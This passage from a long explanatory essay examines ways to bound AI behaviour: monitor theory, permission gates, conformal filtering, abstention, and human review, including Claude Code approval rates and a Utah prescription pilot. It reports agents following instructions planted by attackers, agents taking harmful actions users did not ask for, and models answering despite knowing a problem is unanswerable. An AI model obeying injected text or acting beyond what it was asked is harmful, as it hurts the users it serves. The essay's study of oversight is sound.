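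The paper applies Rice's theorem too broadly, though, by including filters that judge finished text. Such a filter examines one finite output, not the future behaviour of an arbitrary program. For texts up to a fixed length, a complete list of the acceptable ones would settle every case in principle. Nobody can write that list, because people have no exact specification of "harmful" or "true" and often lack the facts. This difficulty, which the paper also raises, is separate from Rice's theorem. It is the one that matters for refunds, because the shop cannot tell from the request whether the item arrived broken.

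The gate guarantees only the property it tested, such as an amount of at most 100 dollars. When the requested action is to run a program the model has written, the gate can check who made the request and which files the program may open, but Rice's theorem applies again if the gate has to predict everything the program will do.

### What a monitor can enforce over time

Some rules concern a series of actions. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor's decisions can depend only on what has happened so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

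Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it. For example, "never pay more than 100 dollars at once" is a safety property, but "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is not, because at any moment the refund might still come. In one of Schneider's examples, the monitor forbids a seller who has been paid for a service to do anything except provide it, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a permission check can prevent a forbidden refund but cannot make the model propose one that is due.

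A monitor that can only halt a program also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule that no customer may wait more than five days is violated at a definite moment, but halting the program doesn't keep that moment from arriving. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later confirmed in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that Schneider's class is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. Gates for AI agents usually return an error and let the agent continue, but Schneider notes that adding this option does not enlarge the class. A monitor that can insert actions can enforce more, but it would need the correct amount to pay a missing refund.

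A more immediate weakness is that the shop's limit applies to each refund separately. An agent can refund 100 dollars to the same customer ten times, paying out 1,000 dollars without exceeding the limit. One-call permits don't solve this by themselves, because the agent can request a new permit for each refund and none of the seven conditions in AGENTCAP adds up earlier payments.

The checker needs a memory. Suppose it keeps the total T already refunded to each customer that day and permits a new refund x only if

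x ≤ 100 and T + x ≤ 300.

After each payment, the checker adds the amount to a running total. The first three refunds of 100 dollars pass and the fourth fails. The spending limit is still a safety property, since the violation would occur at the fourth payment, and Basin and colleagues (2012) place history-based access rules in the class that monitors can enforce. The checker must test and update the total in a single step. Otherwise it could test two simultaneous 100-dollar requests against the same total of 200 dollars and pass both, even though together they exceed the limit.

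More detailed histories allow more precise rules. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a gate called FORGE that records which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email to an outside address only if the email depends on both an untrusted document and confidential data. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action reaches the gate and the recorded facts are accurate. It also assumes that the policy expresses what its author intended.

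### Violations prevented and tasks completed

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), who work for the company Corners, built a program that turns a written policy into a gate. In *NOMOS*, they measured how a gate affects an agent's results on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, using Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model. A violation here is a change to a booking or order that breaks a rule from a separate, hand-written set.

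| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks passed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The size of the effect depends on how one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without a gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the retail gain in the last row shrinks to 0.7 points. The differences in tasks passed could be due to chance, although the airline improvement was statistically significant when a task had to succeed on every one of two, three or four attempts.

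A gate that only blocks actions can still raise the pass rate, because the benchmark compares the final state of the bookings with the correct one. A wrong cancellation makes the task fail, and blocking it may leave the booking correct. With the gate, a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, passed 117 of 250 airline runs, up from 57, but made only 28 changes in total, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of the runs it passed. Leaving the records alone was the right result for those tasks, so the higher score is not evidence that the model had become better at changing bookings.

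Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE raised the average pass rate of three stronger models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The rate for one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 82.5% to 81.0% on the airline tasks.

Permission systems reduce performance more on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the drop in performance on ordinary tasks with no attack. The studies used different attacks and baselines, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems.

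| Study and model | Attacks that succeeded, without the gate | With the gate | Loss in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| Palumbo and colleagues, GPT-4o | 14.1% | 0.9% | 21.2 points |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B, banking only | 46.5% | 0% | 8.3 points |

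The gate that Yu and colleagues built reduced completion of ordinary tasks outside banking by as much as 76 points. Their banking tests show how such a loss arises. A user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The gate permits payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. It therefore blocks payments to an attacker's account, but it also blocks payments to the real creditor's account, even though the model correctly identified it.

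### Bad rules, wide permissions and wrong content

*The Two Boundaries* acknowledges that a gate enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract rules from the written policies and found that many could not work. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for retail because of structural defects like this one. A well-formed rule can also do damage. One that the researchers tried during development refused 96% of the calls it governed in runs that had completed their task.

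Permissions can also be wider than their author intended. Of the 40 retail violations that remained with the gate in place, 21 involved two clauses missing from the extracted rules, one of which governs where a refund may go. Every tool call passed through the gate, but it had no rule against these violations. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao traced some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o to details that their policy had not marked as sensitive. In others, the attacker's text came through a field that they had not labelled as untrusted.

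Even a sound rule can permit an action with the wrong content. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent followed the planted instruction to make a payment but sent the money to someone the user had paid before. The benchmark did not count these runs as successful attacks because the attacker's account received nothing, but the user had not asked for the payments.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) shows that agents can often fail at office work without doing anything forbidden. The benchmark tests agents on customer records, and 165 of its tasks forbid certain actions or changes. In 2,640 attempts at these tasks, agents respected every prohibition 91.2% of the time but completed the whole task only 66.8% of the time. A gate enforcing the prohibitions would have had a violation to block in 232 of the 876 failed attempts. In the other 644, the agent broke no prohibition but still didn't complete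 the task.

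## Withholding answers the system is unsure of

A permission check lets a wrong refund through if no rule forbids it. A system can stop some such errors if it can estimate how likely each answer is to be right. In selective answering, the model writes an answer, a separate procedure gives it a confidence score, and the system delivers it only if the score reaches a threshold, which is a bound like the refund limit. If the score is too low, the system passes the request to a person or returns nothing. The strict forms in Usman's test effectively removed that option.

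*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of withholding uncertain answers to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for declining to answer when errors and refusals each cause a loss. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop 50 dollars and a clerk's review costs 5. Paying automatically has an expected cost of 50 dollars times the chance of error, so the shop should do it only when that chance is below 10%. If clerks became more expensive, the shop should accept a higher chance of error, even though the model had not changed.

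### Coverage and selective accuracy

A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, and selective accuracy is 1 minus the risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a system's performance with a risk–coverage curve, which gives the risk at every level of coverage.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The system delivers only the 600 answers with the highest confidence scores, and 540 of those are right.

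| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Withheld | 160 | 240 | 400 |

Withholding raises the accuracy of delivered answers from 70% to 90% and reduces the number of wrong answers that reach users from 300 to 60, but users also miss 160 right answers. The model still wrote the same 1,000 answers. A model that got 900 of them right would have the same accuracy and deliver 360 more right answers.

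The gain depends entirely on how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. With random scores, about 420 of the 600 delivered answers would be right, which is 70% again. With a perfect ranking, all 600 would be right, and the system could deliver another 100 before its first mistake. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this perfect ranking as a benchmark. If a model's accuracy on all questions is a, the best possible accuracy on delivered answers at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. At 80% coverage, the model in the example could reach at most 87.5%.

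A confidence score can rank answers well even if its values don't match how often the answers are right. If answers with a score of 0.99 are right only 90% of the time, an engineer can rescale the scores to match the actual accuracy, but the same answers stay at the top. Rabanser and Papernot show that such rescaling does little to close the gap to a perfect ranking. Computing the score from a different source can help much more. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With a score based on the average log-likelihood of the answer's tokens, the system could answer only 0.9% of the questions at a 10% error rate. When the model instead judged its own answer in a second step, it could answer 46.3%. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, self-judgement helped only modestly, and adding up the log-likelihoods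 instead of averaging them worked better.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An engineer who picks a threshold by trial and error has no assurance about the error rate on new requests. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, provides one by setting the threshold from examples whose right answers are known. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to free text. Their method deletes doubtful claims from an answer so that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is correct. The user chooses α, the error rate to tolerate. The method has five steps:

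1. Collect n calibration questions like those the system will face, let the model answer them, and split each answer into separate claims. People or a checking program mark each claim as true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. In the most successful version, Mohri and Hashimoto had the model answer the same question five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim.
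3. For each calibration answer, record the highest score of any false claim. A filter that kept only claims above that score would have left no false claim in the answer.
4. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold and merge the rest into a text.

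With 30 calibration questions and a target of 90%, k is 27.9 rounded up, or 28. A new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which one it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 30, that claim's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 31 scores. The filter removes every false claim if that score is no higher than the 28th calibration score, and the chance of this is 28/31, or just over 90%.

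This argument requires correct calibration labels and exchangeability, which means that the new case could have swapped places with any calibration case without changing the odds. It holds for any model and any quality of score. Even random scores would meet the target, but the filter would have to delete many more true claims to do so. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the check that decides whether a claim is true, which needs a reference, from the score, which has to work without one.

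Strict targets make the filter delete more when the calibration set is small. At 95%, the threshold for 30 questions is the highest of the 30 recorded scores, so one confident falsehood can determine how much the filter deletes from every future answer. At 99%, k would be 31, but there are only 30 scores, so the filter has to delete everything.

### Cutting a long answer back to the claims that pass

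Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets and labelled the claims by hand. On short biographies, about 25% of the original answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. The share rose by about 15 percentage points on both real search queries and mathematics problems, with roughly a quarter of the claims removed on the queries and a tenth on the problems.

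Two of their examples show that filtering can leave a reader with less information or no answer. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name, and the filter kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, with his years of birth and death. Asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, GPT-4 got the middle term wrong and gave the total as 3i instead of i. The filter removed the wrong term and the total but kept the two correct steps, so the remaining text was true but didn't answer the question. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning, where a later step may depend on one that the filter has deleted.

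Later studies confirm that the method meets its targets and show that the amount it withholds to do so can vary widely. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters on the same answers to medical questions: the original method, a 2024 version by Cherian and colleagues that adjusts the threshold to each case, and a new version that combines the scores of three language models and sets separate thresholds for different groups of answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) studies systems that search a document collection up to three times before answering. It tests two models on three sets of questions, and its rows in the table give the range over the six combinations.

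| Study and filter | Target | Answers with no false or unsupported claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and colleagues, original method | 90% | 90% | 2% |
| Noh and colleagues, Cherian's version | 90% | 90% | 31% |
| Noh and colleagues, their own method | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Noh and colleagues, their own method | 95% | 95% | 30% |
| Rehman and Yeh | 90% | 88.7% to 91.3% | 20% to 60% |
| Rehman and Yeh | 95% | 95.8% to 97.2% | 4% to 31% |

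The first three filters give the same guarantee and achieve the same rate, but one keeps 25 times as much text as another. A vendor who advertises "90% factuality" therefore hasn't said how much of each answer remains. Better scores explain part of the difference, and they don't require a larger model. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat language models as scorers, while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

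The achieved rates in the table count empty answers as successes, because an answer with no claims contains no false ones. Rehman and Yeh measured a success rate of 96.4% at the 95% target for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but 90% of the answers were empty. A second paper, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), repeats the test with GPT-6 Luna in a system where the model decides whether to search again. The next table leaves out empty answers when it counts successes.

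| Model on Natural Questions | Target | Answers with any claim left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No filter | 100% | 65.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% |

For GPT-4o-mini, raising the target from 80% to 95% removed most of the remaining answers and hardly improved the rest. The filter met its target by withholding answers, because the score no longer separated good answers from bad ones in that range. For GPT-6 Luna, the delivered answers did improve, but the number of fully supported answers per 100 questions fell from 65 to roughly 15. The two systems searched for documents differently, so the table doesn't compare the models themselves.

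### An average over similar cases

The guarantee holds only on average across questions. Suppose four fifths of the questions are easy, and all of the easy answers and half of the hard ones have no false claims after filtering. The filter meets a 90% target, but someone with a hard question has only an even chance of getting an answer without false claims. Noh and colleagues found a smaller gap with the original method. At an 80% target, it succeeded on 84% of the medical answers with a low risk of false claims and 73% of those with a high risk. Setting a separate threshold for each group brought both to about 80%. Engineers can make the groups smaller, but each group needs its own calibration data, and without further assumptions no method can give a useful guarantee for a single answer.

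The average is also over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one, which may be unrepresentative. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half at random, the achieved rate varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration cases. A shop that calibrated its filter on complaints about crockery would have no guarantee after it started selling phones. Most of the achieved rates above come from randomly splitting one collection of questions, which makes the calibration and test questions alike by design. These rates confirm the mathematics but are little evidence of how well a system would work in use. When Noh and colleagues calibrated on easy questions and tested on hard ones, their method missed its 80% target in all three risk groups,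 with rates of 65% to 77%. Reweighting the calibration data to resemble the new questions raised the rates to between 75% and 84%.

Changing the model can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. Success rates could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and success rates dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. Calibrating on data with the same share of false claims brought success rates back to the target but left many more answers empty. Calibrating on data with too small a share did not bring them back to the target, and a developer rarely knows the right share in advance.

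### Is knowing when to abstain a capability?

A threshold adds no right answers, but judging whether an answer is right is itself a task that some models do better than others. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. These results suggest that skill at abstaining does not simply follow from skill at answering.

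Current models still differ in the same way. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and the much smaller LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, at 8%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals. A model that refused every question would score 0%, so a low rate may reflect general caution rather than an ability to tell known facts from unknown ones.

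How cautious a model is depends partly on what its makers reward. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing never lowers the score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that work this way. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state how confident a model must be before it answers. The examiner would then set the level of caution, and the model's score would depend on how well it judged its own answers.

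Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two skills with an exact formula. For a starting model with error rate r₀ on all questions, the risk at coverage c after some change is

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers the change turned into right ones, divided by the number of answers delivered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had answered wrongly. A threshold doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero. In the 1,000-question example, r₀ is 0.3, c is 0.6 and G_dis is 240/400, or 0.6. The risk is therefore 0.5 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.1, which matches the 60 errors in 600 answers.

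The researchers used the formula to compare thresholds with TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats abstention as neutral. Because TruthRL changes the weights, the abstention it teaches is not a bound. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the starting models had got wrong 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained. At the same coverage, a threshold on how closely the starting models' sampled answers agreed in meaning did equally well, with 84.6%. The trained models still made fewer errors because training had also made them better at answering, with an average G_ans of 5.07%.

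Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only to answer correctly, and afterwards withheld answers whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this one had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average. Accuracy training raised the share of right answers in every setting but often weakened the confidence signals of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a model can get better at answering while getting worse at signalling when it is unsure.

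These results are good evidence that abstention does not have to be trained into the weights, at least for factual questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the probe and the agreement score both extract information already in the model, so the results don't show that the skill comes from outside it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution and answer it anyway.

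The view that abstention is a capability therefore holds for how well a system ranks its answers by confidence, but not for where the threshold is set. A better ranking lets a system give more right answers at the same error rate, whereas moving the threshold only trades errors for refusals, which the operator can do at any time. Training controls that trade-off less reliably. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstention adjusted it effectively in tests that included mathematics problems. But when Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings, and a lower reward for abstaining did not always make the model answer more.

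## Limiting a model to advice or to actions a person approves

When a system withholds an answer because its confidence is low, a person has to handle the request instead. An organisation can also involve a person when the system is confident, by letting the model only advise or by requiring a person to review its actions. A person can check things that no written rule covers, such as whether a customer's photo really shows a broken plate. But the right to reject the model's advice or actions prevents errors only if the person using it can recognise them.

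### Four ways to keep a person involved

The shop could involve a clerk in its refunds in four ways. In each, the model proposes a 90-dollar refund to a customer who is owed 40.

| Form | What the clerk does | What happens to the 90-dollar proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Decides on the refund and pays it | Nothing goes out unless the clerk adopts the figure |
| Approval before each action | Accepts or rejects each payment before it runs | The clerk can stop it |
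| Review afterwards | Examines every payment later | The shop has overpaid by 50 dollars and must try to recover them |
| Sampled audit | Examines a random share of payments later | Probably nobody looks at it |

To catch the error, the clerk has to know that the item cost 40 dollars. If the prompt reads only "Refund 90 dollars on order 5512?", the clerk has nothing to compare the amount with. Showing the price as well lets the clerk spot the mistake in seconds. Limiting the model to advice, which is level A2 on the ExxonMobil scale described earlier, is in practice no stricter than requiring approval if the clerk simply copies the model's figure.

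Reviewing actions afterwards requires a complete record of what the system did and some way to undo it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

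A sampled audit is better at measuring errors than at stopping them. If 200 of 1,000 refunds are wrong, a random 10% sample will contain about 20 of them, enough to show the manager that the system has a serious problem. The other 180 or so stay uncorrected. If only five refunds are wrong, the sample has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all of them.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal (such as a chief executive) has the right to choose a project, and an agent (such as a division manager) looks into the options and recommends one. The principal can always overrule the agent, but a principal who knows nothing about the options does best to accept the recommendation, because a blind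 choice could turn out much worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

Let B be the principal's profit from the best project, E the chance that the principal learns enough to pick it, and e the chance that the agent learns enough to recommend one. The agent's favourite project earns the principal a fraction α of B on average. If g(E) is the cost of the principal's own investigation, the principal can expect

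E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E).

The first term covers cases where the principal knows enough to decide. The second covers cases where the principal approves a recommendation without being able to judge it, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, so applying the formula to an AI model is an analogy. Here e is how often the model can produce a usable proposal, and α is how good its proposals are. Human agents lower α by favouring their own interests, but a model can lower it just by making mistakes.

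A more capable model gains real authority in two ways, even if a person must still approve every action. First, the chance of unexamined approval, (1 − E)e, rises directly with e, the chance that the model has a usable proposal. Second, the person has less reason to check, because the best level of investigation, E, satisfies g′(E) = (1 − αe)B, and the right-hand side shrinks as e grows. Suppose α is 0.8 and g′(E) = BE, so the best E is 1 − αe. When the model has a usable proposal half the time, the person should investigate 60% of cases, and the model effectively decides 20%. When it has one 90% of the time, the person should investigate only 28%, and the model effectively decides 65%.

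This shift can be sensible. In the example, the principal's expected payoff, after the cost of checking, rises from 0.58B to 0.76B. Someone who relies more on a better adviser usually gets better results but is less likely to notice when the adviser is wrong.

An uninformed principal still has some power. In one variant of Aghion and Tirole's model, one project would lose the principal money, and the principal approves a recommendation only if the agent proves that the recommended project is not that one. The proof must be hard information, which the principal can verify. Similarly, a clerk with no time to investigate could reject every refund request that arrives without the order record. The AI model's statement that it had checked the price would be soft information, which the clerk would have no reason to accept as proof.

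Aghion and Tirole also analyse review after the agent has acted, which they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can step in later at a cost. A rational principal steps in only when the loss exceeds that cost. If recovering an overpayment costs the shop 60 dollars in staff time and goodwill, the shop will leave a 50-dollar error alone even after finding it.

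### What people do with right and wrong advice

If the theory applies to AI advice, people who know less about a task should follow wrong advice more often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

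| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. When they were wrong, the error rate was about 80% for the least experienced group and still 55% for the most experienced. All the radiologists had the same formal authority to reject a suggestion, but the most experienced were much better at using it.

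Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar effect among management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, also from 2023. They designed a business problem for which GPT-4 tended to give a convincing but wrong answer. Consultants working alone solved it about 84% of the time, while two groups with access to GPT-4 solved it about 60% and 70% of the time. The same readiness to use the model's output helped on other tasks that suited GPT-4, where graders rated the work of consultants who used it more than 40% higher in quality.

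*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people alone outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI when the AI alone was better. If that pattern holds, a reviewer who improves accuracy today may reduce it after the next model upgrade. There may still be other good reasons to keep the reviewer, such as legal responsibility or protection against rare disasters.

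The models in these studies are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The findings about how people respond to a model's advice are more likely to still hold. A better model gives wrong advice less often, but its remaining mistakes may be harder for a reviewer to spot.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

An agent that works for hours can ask for permission hundreds of times. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

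A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

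A reviewer who misses that many errors barely changes a system's accuracy. In the original shop example, 30 of every 100 proposed refunds were wrong. Even with full formal authority over every payment, a clerk who caught wrong refunds at the testers' average rate would stop about four of them, and the share of payments that were correct would rise from 70% to 73%.

Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

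The company published these results to support a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The comparison also doesn't measure how many harmless commands each check would have blocked. Among real-world sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

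The same users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. A rejection may only mean that the user wants something changed, so the rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Still, the contrast fits the theory. Users can judge a plan because they know what they want built. Judging a single command takes technical knowledge of its effects, and users have to do it dozens of times a day.

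Many users have also given up formal authority over commands. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. In this mode, the system goes back to asking the user only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so people see fewer requests. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

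### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot limits what the system may prescribe and uses three of the four forms of human review. Patients, who must be at least 18, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The system then analyses the images and produces a treatment plan. It handles only mild to moderate acne. Patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which patients apply to the skin (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told the local news outlet KSL that the company's clinicians handle any other medication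 (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

The list works like the shop's 100-dollar limit. For example, it excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, no matter how strongly the system's analysis supports using it. But the list doesn't affect whether the diagnosis is right. The errors in the table below are well-known mistakes in dermatology, not reported failures of Nolla's system.

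| Possible error | Does the list prevent it? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing an unsuitable oral drug | Yes | No check needed |
| Treating rosacea or a yeast infection of the hair follicles as acne | No | A physician who recognises the condition, or a lack of improvement |
| Rating severe acne as moderate | No | A physician who sees the severity, or later scarring |
| Missing a hormonal disorder that causes the acne | No | Questions about other symptoms, or a blood test |
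| Choosing a listed cream that is unsuitable in pregnancy | No | An accurate answer about pregnancy |

In each of the last four cases, the prescription would be wrong but valid. A wrong cream is likely to do less harm than a wrong oral drug, which is a good reason to start with creams. But a misdiagnosed patient may go without proper treatment for months.

Human review is supposed to catch such errors, and it becomes lighter in stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of them:

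1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician. (Becker's describes the sample as weekly.)

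To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Two reviewers are much safer than one only if they make different mistakes. If each physician misses half of the wrong prescriptions and their mistakes are independent, both approve only a quarter of them. But if both physicians see the same photos and suggested treatment, they are likely to miss many of the same errors, such as a yeast infection that looks like acne in the photos. A test or an in-person examination could supply the missing information, but a third physician looking at the same photos could not.

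The 95% target has a related weakness because it measures agreement between the system and physicians who have already seen its recommendation, and the mammogram experiment showed that a suggestion can strongly influence even experienced readers. Nolla would get better evidence by having some physicians prescribe for the same patients without seeing the system's choices, then comparing their prescriptions with the system's. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, but KSL's report gives no error rate for them.

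The first stage could also meet the requirement of no serious adverse events by chance. If 3% of patients had such an event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100, so a first stage with no events can't rule out rates somewhat below 3%. With no events among 500 patients, the corresponding rate is 0.6%. A four-week stage could also easily miss a wrong diagnosis whose only sign is that the patient fails to improve, because acne treatments often take two or three months to show their full effect.

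In the third stage, each prescription has a 10% chance of being included in the monthly sample. If the system wrote 20 wrong prescriptions in a month, there would be about a 12% chance that the sample contained none of them. A physician also sees every side effect and referral, which partly makes up for this by directing attention to patients for whom something has visibly gone wrong. Patients report their progress each week, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. A patient whose rosacea gets neither better nor much worse depends more on that weekly report than on the monthly sample.

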